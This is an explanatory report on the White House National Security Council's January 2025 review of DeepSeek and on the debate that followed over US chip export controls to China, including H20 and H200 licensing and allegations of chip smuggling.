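# The White House National Security Council review of DeepSeek, January 2025

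## What the White House said in January 2025 and what is known of the review

On January 28, 2025, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the National Security Council (NSC) was looking into the national security implications of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company. About a week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivaled leading American systems and that the company said it had built for far less money. The release alarmed investors, and on January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in Wall Street's history. Officials in Washington were also in dispute at the time over how far to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Press reports soon called the NSC's inquiry a review. Officials said only a few sentences about it openly, and no findings have become public.

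The NSC is the White House body that advises the president on security policy and coordinates the agencies that carry it out. The president chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense and energy, according to the court in *Main Street Legal Services, Inc. v. National Security Council*, a lawsuit over access to the council's records. Its staff work under the national security adviser, who in January 2025 was Mike Waltz.

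The NSC does not license exports or ban software, so another part of the government would have had to act on whatever it concluded about DeepSeek. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls, the US rules that require a government license to send certain goods or technology abroad. When the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, discussed sales of one Nvidia chip to China in the summer of 2025, he said that BIS would weigh the costs and benefits of each license application, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China Highest-End Chip Tech* (2025).

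### DeepSeek and the market fall

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund. GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?* reports that the company claimed to have spent only about $6 million on training its model, a figure critics called dishonest. DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Quartz described its performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which its researchers said they had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

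By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that day, erasing $593 billion of its value, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 3.1%, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company could match the leading AI companies with fewer and weaker chips, those companies might not need to buy so many of Nvidia's best ones.

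President Trump spoke about DeepSeek the same day to House Republicans at his Doral resort near Miami. The Hill reported that he said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries" but could turn out to be positive, because American companies might get the same results for less money. Leavitt said Trump made the wake-up remark to reporters aboard Air Force One that night, and he may well have made it twice.

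### The briefing of January 28

Leavitt gave her first briefing the next afternoon. She announced a seat in the briefing room for "new media" and gave the first question to Mike Allen of Axios. Allen asked whether the president saw anything "fishy" about DeepSeek's origins or cost. He also asked whether China's ability to make models more quickly and cheaply could affect American thinking about expanding data centers and chip manufacturing.

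The White House's official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt*, shows that she answered neither part of Allen's question directly. She repeated the president's "wake-up call" remark, blamed the Biden administration for China's progress, and pointed to Trump's orders loosening AI regulation and his appointment of David Sacks as AI and crypto "czar." She then raised the national security implications, which Allen had not mentioned, and said she had spoken with the NSC that morning. "They are looking into what those may be," she said, promising to share an update with Allen when she had one. Allen then asked whether the United States had fallen behind. She said no, and that the president was confident of restoring American dominance. DeepSeek did not come up again in the briefing.

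Her wording committed the White House to very little. "What those may be" leaves open whether the NSC had found any implications at all, and "they" could mean a senior director with a staff or a single official. She also did not specify what she meant by "DeepSeek." The phone app, which stores its users' data in China, raises questions about privacy and espionage. The downloadable model can run on an American company's servers and send nothing to China, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to CBS News that week. The chips behind the model raise questions about export controls. Reviewing each of these would have required different experts and involved a different agency.

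Leavitt cited a conversation when she described the DeepSeek review, and no written order, scope, deadline or named lead for the NSC's work has since come to light. An inquiry she described in the same briefing, into the vetting of refugees and visa applicants, was much more clearly defined. She cited a signed executive order requiring the secretary of state to examine the vetting process and report back to the president.

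### Whether the Biden administration "sat on their hands"

Leavitt said officials in the previous administration "sat on their hands" while China developed its AI. That claim is easier to check because the dates of that administration's rules are known.

In October 2022 BIS cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from much of the equipment for making them. Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group critical of the controls, dates their start to that year and notes expansions in 2023 and 2024. *US probing if DeepSeek got Nvidia chips from firms in Singapore*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Edge Singapore, reports that Nvidia responded to the first limits by designing the H800, a chip that fell just below them, for the Chinese market, and designed the still weaker H20 after the administration banned the H800 in October 2023. The 2023 rules also covered more than 40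 other countries through which officials feared chips might travel, including most of the Middle East and part of Southeast Asia.

In December 2024, the administration added further curbs aimed at China's own production of semiconductors for advanced AI. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it announced a rule that extended licensing requirements to most of the world, except a handful of allies. A large shipment to a country such as Singapore would need a license, but a shipment of fewer than about 1,700 processors would need only a notification.

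The charge is therefore false as a description of what the Biden administration did. Axios made the same point within hours in *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, though it mistakenly called the measures executive orders, when they were Commerce Department rules. A narrower criticism, that the administration set its first limits too loosely, fits the dates better, but Leavitt did not make it. For roughly a year, between the first limits and the second, Nvidia could lawfully sell China the chip on which DeepSeek says it trained V3.

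### From "looking into" to "review"

Axios, Allen's outlet, kept Leavitt's phrase "looking into" in quotation marks in its headline. The Reuters story, which ran as Geo News' *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*, said the NSC "is reviewing the app's implications," changing the verb and narrowing the subject to the app. It also carried Sacks's suggestion that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of American models. Quartz then wrote that the NSC was "reviewing" the matter and cited Axios, even though Axios had written "looking into." By January 30, TechNode was running the headline *US investigates DeepSeek over national security concerns* (2025), but its article's only evidence about the NSC was Leavitt's statement.

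So the language became stronger over two days without any new information about what the NSC was doing. "Review" is a fair word for what Leavitt described, as long as readers don't take it to mean a formal proceeding that must end in a decision. *White House evaluates security risk* (2025), an early AFP story in The Express Tribune, avoided that implication by noting that Leavitt "did not indicate that the White House would take any action" afterward.

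The National Security Council review is easy to confuse with another that was in progress at the time. In his America First Trade Policy memorandum, which he signed on taking office, Trump told the secretaries of state and commerce to examine the export control system and recommend changes. When the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP, a panel on competition with China, wrote to Waltz about DeepSeek and asked for measures "as part of the review," they meant this export control review.

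NSC spokesman Brian Hughes told CBS News by email that the council and other parts of the government "work in many ways to address concerns involving AI, China and data security" (*DeepSeek AI raises national security concerns, U.S. officials say*). This general statement added almost nothing to what was known of the review, and Hughes neither confirmed nor denied a distinct inquiry into DeepSeek.

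Bloomberg provided better evidence that someone in the White House was looking into DeepSeek. On January 31, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it reported that officials in the White House and the FBI were trying to establish whether DeepSeek had bought banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore (Bloomberg Law, *US Probing If DeepSeek Got Nvidia Chips From Firms in Singapore*, 2025). The FBI declined to comment and the White House did not immediately respond. The White House officials may have included NSC staff, but Bloomberg did not name the council or connect the probe with Leavitt's announcement, so it is unclear whether both concerned the same effort.

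### The promised update

Trump made the first White House statement relevant to the question on February 7, ten days after the briefing. As he sat with the Japanese prime minister in the Oval Office, a reporter asked whether he believed DeepSeek was a national security threat. He said "No" and called cheaper AI "a very good development, not a bad development." The Internet Governance Project praised the answer as forthright but left out a condition that appears in the transcript, The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan* (2025). Trump said the country would benefit "if it's correct what's going on now."

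Trump's answer is not evidence of the review's outcome. He did not mention the NSC or say that anyone had briefed him, and his answer matched what he had told House Republicans on January 27, before Leavitt's announcement. In public, at least, he did not share the alarm of the lawmakers pressing his national security adviser for tighter controls.

Waltz took reporters' questions in the briefing room on February 20. The American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt* (2025) records nearly an hour of remarks and questions, none of which mention DeepSeek. Waltz spoke about Ukraine, hostages, Gaza and the Chinese Communist Party's presence around the Panama Canal, and reporters asked him mostly about Ukraine. Leavitt did not return to her promise, and no one asked her about it.

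In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to DealStreetAsia's *US looking to ban DeepSeek from government devices*. A response would have been a natural place to mention an NSC finding, if one existed and officials were free to discuss it. Later news came from other parts of the government. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to a Commerce Department trade blacklist, but the administration was holding off on doing so in June 2026, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security barred the company's technology from civilian agencies' systems, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek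 From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

Searches of news coverage up to December 2026 found no update of the kind Leavitt promised, and no statement from an NSC spokesman more specific than Hughes's. The searches included the full transcript of only one White House briefing after January 28, the one on February 20, so they could have missed a passing remark on another day. A published report or formal announcement would be much harder to miss.

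The NSC's leadership also changed. On May 1, 2025, CBS News reported that Waltz and his deputy were stepping down, according to Bloomberg (Sullivan and Martin, 2025, *National security advisor Mike Waltz to step down, CBS says*). Nothing public connects the departures with DeepSeek. They could have interrupted the review, but it may already have been over by then, three months after Leavitt spoke.

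### Why the silence proves little

The NSC does not normally publish its work, so the absence of news is only weak evidence that it never completed an assessment. An assessment of a Chinese company would probably draw on intelligence, and the NSC could have completed one, classified it and sent it to the president without telling the press. There would also be no news if a few staff members had read about R1 for a week and then stopped.

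Outsiders also have no legal way to find out. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal "agency," and the NSC complied with it for about two decades, under Presidents Ford, Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush. The council changed its position during a lawsuit over White House records brought by the journalist Scott Armstrong and the National Security Archive, a research institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Armstrong Argument Scheduled in D.C. Circuit*, written before the hearing, explained the council's new argument that the act did not cover it because its only function was to advise and assist the president.

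In 1996, in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that the NSC was not an "establishment in the executive branch" under the statute. The test was whether the council exercised enough authority independent of the president. *FOIA and the NSC* (1997) called Judge Douglas Ginsburg's opinion for the court crucial. Judge David Tatel, dissenting, thought the council did have enough independent authority, in areas such as information security, and noted that it had discovered its exemption only while the case was pending.

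Even if Tatel's view had prevailed, a request for the DeepSeek papers might have failed, because the act exempts classified records and records of internal deliberation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted in a footnote that the plaintiff in a later suit against the NSC had conceded that "many, if not all," of the documents it wanted might fall under such exemptions. The NSC has historically treated most of its files as presidential records, which go to the president's library when the term ends. If it follows that practice, any papers from the review will remain with the White House until January 2029.

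## The argument over whether DeepSeek showed that chip controls had failed

On January 29, 2025, the day after Leavitt's briefing, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Waltz about DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was its senior Democrat. Commentators were already asking whether R1 proved that US limits on chip sales had failed. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi rejected that conclusion, arguing that DeepSeek had taken advantage of gaps in the controls and that the government should close them.

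### The requests to Waltz

They first asked Waltz to consider controls on the H20, the weaker Nvidia chip that companies could still sell to China without a license, and on chips like it. They also asked him to crack down on chips designed for inference, which means running a trained model.

The lawmakers also asked Waltz to consider changing federal purchasing rules so that agencies could not buy AI systems based on Chinese models, except for intelligence and research. To restrict such systems in critical infrastructure, they asked him to consider using Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order that lets the Commerce Department block dealings in foreign adversaries' information technology. They cited DeepSeek's privacy policy as proof that users' data went to China.

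The last request was about diversion, in which controlled chips reach a barred buyer through a third country or a front company. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wanted strict licensing for shipments to "countries like Singapore" unless those countries cracked down on onward shipment to China.

Most of these requests were mildly worded, asking Waltz to "consider" measures or "look for ways" to strengthen them. The next day, Moolenaar called on the government to block DeepSeek's operations in the United States, which the letter had not requested. His statement appears in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

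The letter also blurred who was reviewing what by asking Waltz to act as part of the export control review, which Trump had assigned on January 20 to the secretaries of state and commerce. Trump's memorandum, the Federal Register's *America First Trade Policy* (2025), told them to look for loopholes, assess enforcement and report to him by April 1. He addressed it to nine officials, but not to the national security adviser. Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, described the assignment the same way in his written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025).

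Further down, the lawmakers referred to "any review conducted by the NSC on the effectiveness of export controls." They did not mention Leavitt's announcement, and she had not said that the NSC was examining export controls. They may simply have wanted Waltz, whose staff coordinated the agencies, to press their case with State and Commerce. A later change in the chip rules could have resulted from the April report without any contribution from the NSC's look at DeepSeek.

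The idea of restricting the H20 was older than both the letter and the review. According to the Bloomberg article in The Edge Singapore, Trump officials were in early conversations about restricting the chip that same week, and the debate had begun at the end of Biden's term. The government acted on the idea in April 2025, when it required a license for the H20.

### What DeepSeek said it used

DeepSeek gave its own account of its chips in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which came out a month before the market fall. The company measured the work in GPU hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. The main training of V3 took 2,664,000 hours on H800 chips. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

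2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Its cluster had 2,048 of the chips, so the whole job would have taken about two months:

2,788,000 hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

The famous figure of about $6 million is therefore the estimated rent for a single successful training of V3. DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and trial experiments. The researchers Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, add that it also leaves out staff time, data and infrastructure. Buying the chips would also cost far more than renting them for two months. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei put the price of 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation at around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million.

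The figure does not cover R1 either. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 a second stage of training, in which it learned to reason through problems by trial and error. Amodei guessed that this stage was "probably very cheap," since every company was then spending little on it.

Moolenaar told Americans to be skeptical of DeepSeek's stated costs. Outsiders could not audit them, but a rough calculation makes the reported 2,664,000 chip hours plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and uses 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Over the reported hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, around a third of an H800's peak speed in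 the usual 16-bit arithmetic. Well-run training often reaches that rate. The calculation can't show which chips DeepSeek used or how many others it had.

Internal Nvidia records that Moolenaar obtained a year later are weak confirmation of the number, because the Nvidia staff were probably repeating DeepSeek's own claim. In his January 2026 letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, quoted the staff as reporting that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training," which is exactly how DeepSeek had put it in the summary of its technical report (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The records are better evidence for Moolenaar's other point, that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help.

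### The claim about the H20

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi justified their first request by telling Waltz that DeepSeek's new model "made extensive use" of the H20. Their footnote cites Heim's essay, but the version that the newsletter ChinaTalk reprinted does not support the claim. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek trained on H800s. They described the H20 as still on sale, less suited to training but strong at running models, and did not say that DeepSeek had used it extensively. DeepSeek's technical report lists only H800s for V3's training. The evidence does support the lawmakers' statement in their next paragraph that DeepSeek made "extensive use" of the H800.

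DeepSeek may well have had H20s. Reuters reported on January 31 that it "apparently" did, in an article RTÉ published as *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips*. DeepSeek could have used them to serve R1 to the public or to generate training data, but none of these sources establishes how much it did either.

The case for controlling the H20 did not depend on the mistake. Reasoning models need a lot of computing power after training because they write out their intermediate steps. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies already used 60 to 80% of their computing power for deployment. The speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory limits much of that work, and the H20 could move data quickly. The United States had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 there.

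### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

On the day of the letter, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published nearly the opposite view. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who can't solve problems by adding more chips have to use the ones they have efficiently. If China later learned to make advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the efficient methods. The commentary also noted that the controls were already weakened by a black market in chips and by companies' ability to rent computing power abroad without possessing any chips.

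DeepSeek's technical report describes plenty of ingenuity, as one would expect if this argument were right. The company's engineers did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. But these methods save money even for companies with as many chips as they want, so DeepSeek's use of them doesn't show that export controls were the cause.

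Amodei argued that the savings were roughly in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by roughly another factor of two. Together, these factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is $45 million, which is in the range he gave for Sonnet. The arithmetic works, but the inputs are his own estimates, and he had an interest in the answer because he runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had campaigned for stronger controls.

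The Brookings argument also depends on DeepSeek having been short of chips, and even supporters of the controls disagreed about whether it was. Amodei thought the company was not much more constrained than its American rivals. Heim and Huang called the gap in computing power its "primary constraint," but they also wrote that for DeepSeek's purposes the H800 performed about as well as the H100, the better chip sold in the United States. They added that DeepSeek had earlier run a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older model, and had probably needed plentiful chips to find its efficiency gains by trial and error.

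### The case that the controls came late

The dates support the lawmakers' view more than the claim that controls had been tried and had failed. By Amodei's account, DeepSeek trained V3 in the last months of 2024, about a year after the October 2023 ban on H800 sales. But a ban on new sales doesn't affect chips already in Chinese data centers, so V3 is weak evidence about the 2023 rules. It is a much better test of the original October 2022 limits, which did little to stop it. Nvidia had met those limits with a chip nearly as useful to DeepSeek as the one they banned.

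Some people who wanted tighter controls did use the word "failure." On February 3, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Lutnick, copying Waltz, that DeepSeek "is an export control failure" (Warren and Hawley 2025). They blamed the Commerce Department for leaving the H800 loophole open for more than a year under pressure from Nvidia and other chipmakers. They asked Lutnick to restrict the H20, strengthen the worldwide licensing rule that Biden officials had issued in January, and review how DeepSeek had obtained its chips. The Brookings commentary also found fault with the controls but drew the opposite lesson.

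Warren and Hawley thought that if controls had been imposed promptly, DeepSeek "would likely not have been able to train R1 as effectively." That is a reasonable guess, but they went too far in saying that DeepSeek should not have been able to acquire H800s at all, because they explain in their letter that the rules had allowed the sales.

Both the House letter and Heim and Huang's essay cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as evidence that the controls hurt. "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips," he said in an interview that ChinaTalk published in November 2024, two months before the argument over R1. His statement is good evidence that he felt the shortage, since he had no obvious reason to make US policy look effective.

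Another of Liang's remarks is weaker support than it looks. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek's leadership had acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. In the words they quote, Liang said that his side needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and that a twofold gap in data efficiency doubled that again. He was estimating how much extra computing would make up for less efficient methods, not how many chips DeepSeek had compared with its rivals. An embargo would not by itself produce that gap in efficiency.

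The claim that the controls came late can excuse almost any result, since its supporters can blame a Chinese success on a loophole and cite a setback as proof that the policy works. But Heim and Huang did propose a test. Chinese companies were still using data centers they had built before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, and the controls would be tested when the companies had to replace or expand them, especially if new models needed 100,000 chips to train. Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that what mattered was whether China could get millions in 2026 and 2027.

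Heim and Huang also responded to the argument that efficiency makes chips matter less. They distinguished an "access effect," in which a small company can match last year's best model with fewer chips, from a "performance effect," in which a company with many chips uses the same methods to build something better. If both effects are real, DeepSeek's techniques would also help American companies once they copied them.

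### The suspicion of evasion

Other officials suspected that DeepSeek had broken the rules. At Lutnick's confirmation hearing before the Senate Commerce Committee on January 29, Senator Deb Fischer asked him about Chinese threats in technology. He said DeepSeek had "bought tons of" Nvidia's chips and "found their ways around it," and he promised to be "very strong" on the matter (Rev transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*). Bloomberg took him to be suggesting that the company had evaded export controls (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'*, 2025). He also called it "nonsense" to think that DeepSeek had done everything aboveboard (Washington Examiner, *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*).

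Lutnick offered Fischer no evidence, and his phrase would also describe a lawful purchase. Buying H800s while Nvidia could still sell them got around the controls without violating them. Lutnick was also still a nominee, so he was not speaking for a department that had investigated.

Within two days the press was reporting government inquiries. Bloomberg described one by the White House and the FBI, and Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used chips that companies could not legally ship to China. Reuters's only source, who was unnamed, said that officials had tracked organized smuggling out of Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Reuters could not determine whether DeepSeek had any such chips and did not mention the NSC's review.

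Much of the suspicion rested on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had some 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. The Hopper generation includes the H800 and the H20, which DeepSeek could have bought lawfully, and the H100, which US rules had barred from China since its release. People repeated the figure inconsistently. Heim and Huang described a cluster of 50,000 H800s. Amodei had said "50,000 H100's" in interviews and corrected himself in a footnote to his essay, where he described a mix of all three chips. He warned that the report might not be true, and reasoned that if DeepSeek had H100s, someone must have smuggled them. Later in the same paragraph he wrote that some of DeepSeek's chips "seem very likely to have been smuggled," a conclusion that Reuters quoted without the condition.

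In a statement that Amodei quotes, Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant." It also told reporters that it acts on any information that its partners are breaking the law. Nvidia knows more than most about where its chips go, but it can lose track of them after a resale, and it stood to lose business if Washington tightened the rules.

### What Singapore's 22% shows

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi based their request about Singapore on Nvidia's reported revenue from customers there. In the quarter that ended on October 27, 2024, those customers accounted for $7.7 billion of the company's $35.1 billion in revenue, or 22%, up from 15% a year earlier. The $7.7 billion looks suspicious for a small country, especially as it exceeded the $5.4 billion from China and Hong Kong together.

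But Nvidia assigned revenue to the place where it sent the bill. According to the same filing, most of the goods went elsewhere and shipments to Singapore were "insignificant." On February 1 the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) repeated Nvidia's public explanation that large Western companies use their Singapore offices to buy products bound for the United States and other Western countries. It also repeated Nvidia's public statement that the company had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry announced no finding of its own. Later that month a Singapore minister, Tan See Leng, said that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical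 Shipments* (2025).

The 22% therefore does not measure how many chips passed through Singapore, let alone how many went on to China. The small deliveries also do not prove that the country's traders did nothing wrong. A front company could be billed in Singapore and have the chips sent to Malaysia, and someone else could then send them on. Quantities that are insignificant to Nvidia could also be very large for DeepSeek. At Amodei's rough price of $20,000 a chip, a cluster the size of the one that trained V3 would account for about 0.1% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, well within the 1% that Tan described as small. Investigators would have needed to trace individual orders to the machines' final location to find out whether DeepSeek had bought banned chips.

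## Chip policy toward China and DeepSeek from April 2025 to late 2026

On April 9, 2025, ten weeks after Leavitt's announcement, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China. The H20 was useful for running reasoning models because it moved data quickly, and the requirement also covered any chip that could match its speed. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The actual charge was $4.5 billion because the company found other uses for some of the materials.

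The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly rather than publishing a rule, which would have included its reasons. Nvidia said officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Commerce Department said it was acting on the president's directive to safeguard national and economic security. Neither explanation mentioned DeepSeek or the NSC. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked Waltz for such a control in a January letter, but Trump officials were already discussing one by then, so the timing can't show whether the letter or the review influenced the decision.

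### From the H20 to the H200

Senators Warren and Hawley had cited DeepSeek as a reason to strengthen the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the worldwide licensing rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued under Biden in January 2025. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It gave two reasons unrelated to DeepSeek, saying that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries that it placed in a second tier.

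The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. Some asked whether they still needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, a requirement that dated from November 2023. They did, but BIS did not confirm this until May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

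The administration reversed itself on the H20 in July 2025, when Nvidia said officials had assured it of licenses. The license requirement remained, but the government was now willing to grant them. In August, Trump confirmed the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation setting out the revenue share. Lawyers questioned whether the arrangement was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging fees for license applications.

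On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the policy into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny applications to send such chips to China, but it would now decide them case by case.

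To qualify, a chip must fall below a limit on memory speed and score under 21,000 on a measure called total processing performance. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H200 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H20 scores about 2,400, so the administration was willing to consider selling China a chip with nearly seven times the processing power of the one it had restricted nine months earlier. The difference in memory speed is only about 20%. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits; the B200, for example, scores about 36,000.

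BIS attached conditions, many of which protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from US customers, and it may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped for use in the United States. China could therefore receive up to a third of the two countries' combined total, and BIS set no absolute ceiling. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China, so these companies had a better chance of getting H200s delivered inside China than abroad.

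The preamble presents the change as necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It does not mention DeepSeek or the NSC.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack." This was the administration's main argument for the sales. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's software, and moving their work to a Chinese chip takes time and money. Sales also bring Nvidia revenue for research and deny that revenue to Huawei, its main Chinese rival. On this view, a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from competition.

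Opponents reply that computing power is the resource Chinese AI companies most lack, as DeepSeek's founder had complained. An H200 can train and run models as soon as it is installed, while any dependence on Nvidia would take years to give Washington leverage. Washington could then use that leverage only if it were willing to cut off supplies.

Beijing's actions have weakened the case for keeping China dependent on American chips. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States allowed its sale again, and Nvidia reported that its H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025 were insignificant. In February 2026, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had withheld its new model from Nvidia and AMD, though it could not determine why. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies thought the move was probably part of a Chinese government effort to put American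 hardware at a disadvantage. He expected it to do Nvidia little harm, partly because AI coding tools had cut the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks." If he is right, the same tools make it easier for Chinese developers to switch away from Nvidia's chips.

Chips that Beijing keeps its companies from buying don't speed up Chinese AI, so its reluctance also limits the harm that opponents fear. But Chinese officials can let in enough chips to relieve a shortage while steering long-term investment toward Huawei. If they do, the United States would suffer the harm that opponents describe and gain little of the dependence that Lutnick wanted.

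### The accusations against DeepSeek

In June 2025, three weeks before Nvidia announced the return of the H20, a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously to Reuters, accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying that DeepSeek "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide" such support. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official also alleged that the company shared user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had H100s acquired after the US ban. DeepSeek had also allegedly tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips.

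TVB News' *US official* (2025) repeats the most specific evidence in the accounts, that procurement records for the People's Liberation Army referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times. These references show that the military was interested in DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download the models, so an army research institute could use them without ever dealing with the company. The number of references cannot establish the official's claim that DeepSeek's support for the military went "above and beyond open-source access," which is the part of the accusation that would implicate the company itself.

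Nvidia responded that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* that September that they had trained R1 on 512 H800s. Neither statement rules out that DeepSeek had H100s and used them for something else.

In December 2025, the technology publication The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). The smugglers reportedly installed the chips in data centers in countries that permitted their sale, waited for equipment makers to inspect them, then took the machines apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such a scheme farfetched and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it, but that it pursued every tip.

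In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official similarly told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, according to the Deccan Herald's version of the story.

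The government's willingness to make the claim adds some weight to The Information's account, and an intelligence source would explain the refusal to elaborate. But both accounts rely on anonymous sources and may go back to the same information. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the American chips from the model. That may be true, but it means finding no such signs after the release would not count against the accusation. The chips' location also matters, because renting Blackwells in a foreign data center might have broken no US rule at the time, whereas a cluster in Inner Mongolia would mean someone had moved banned chips into China.

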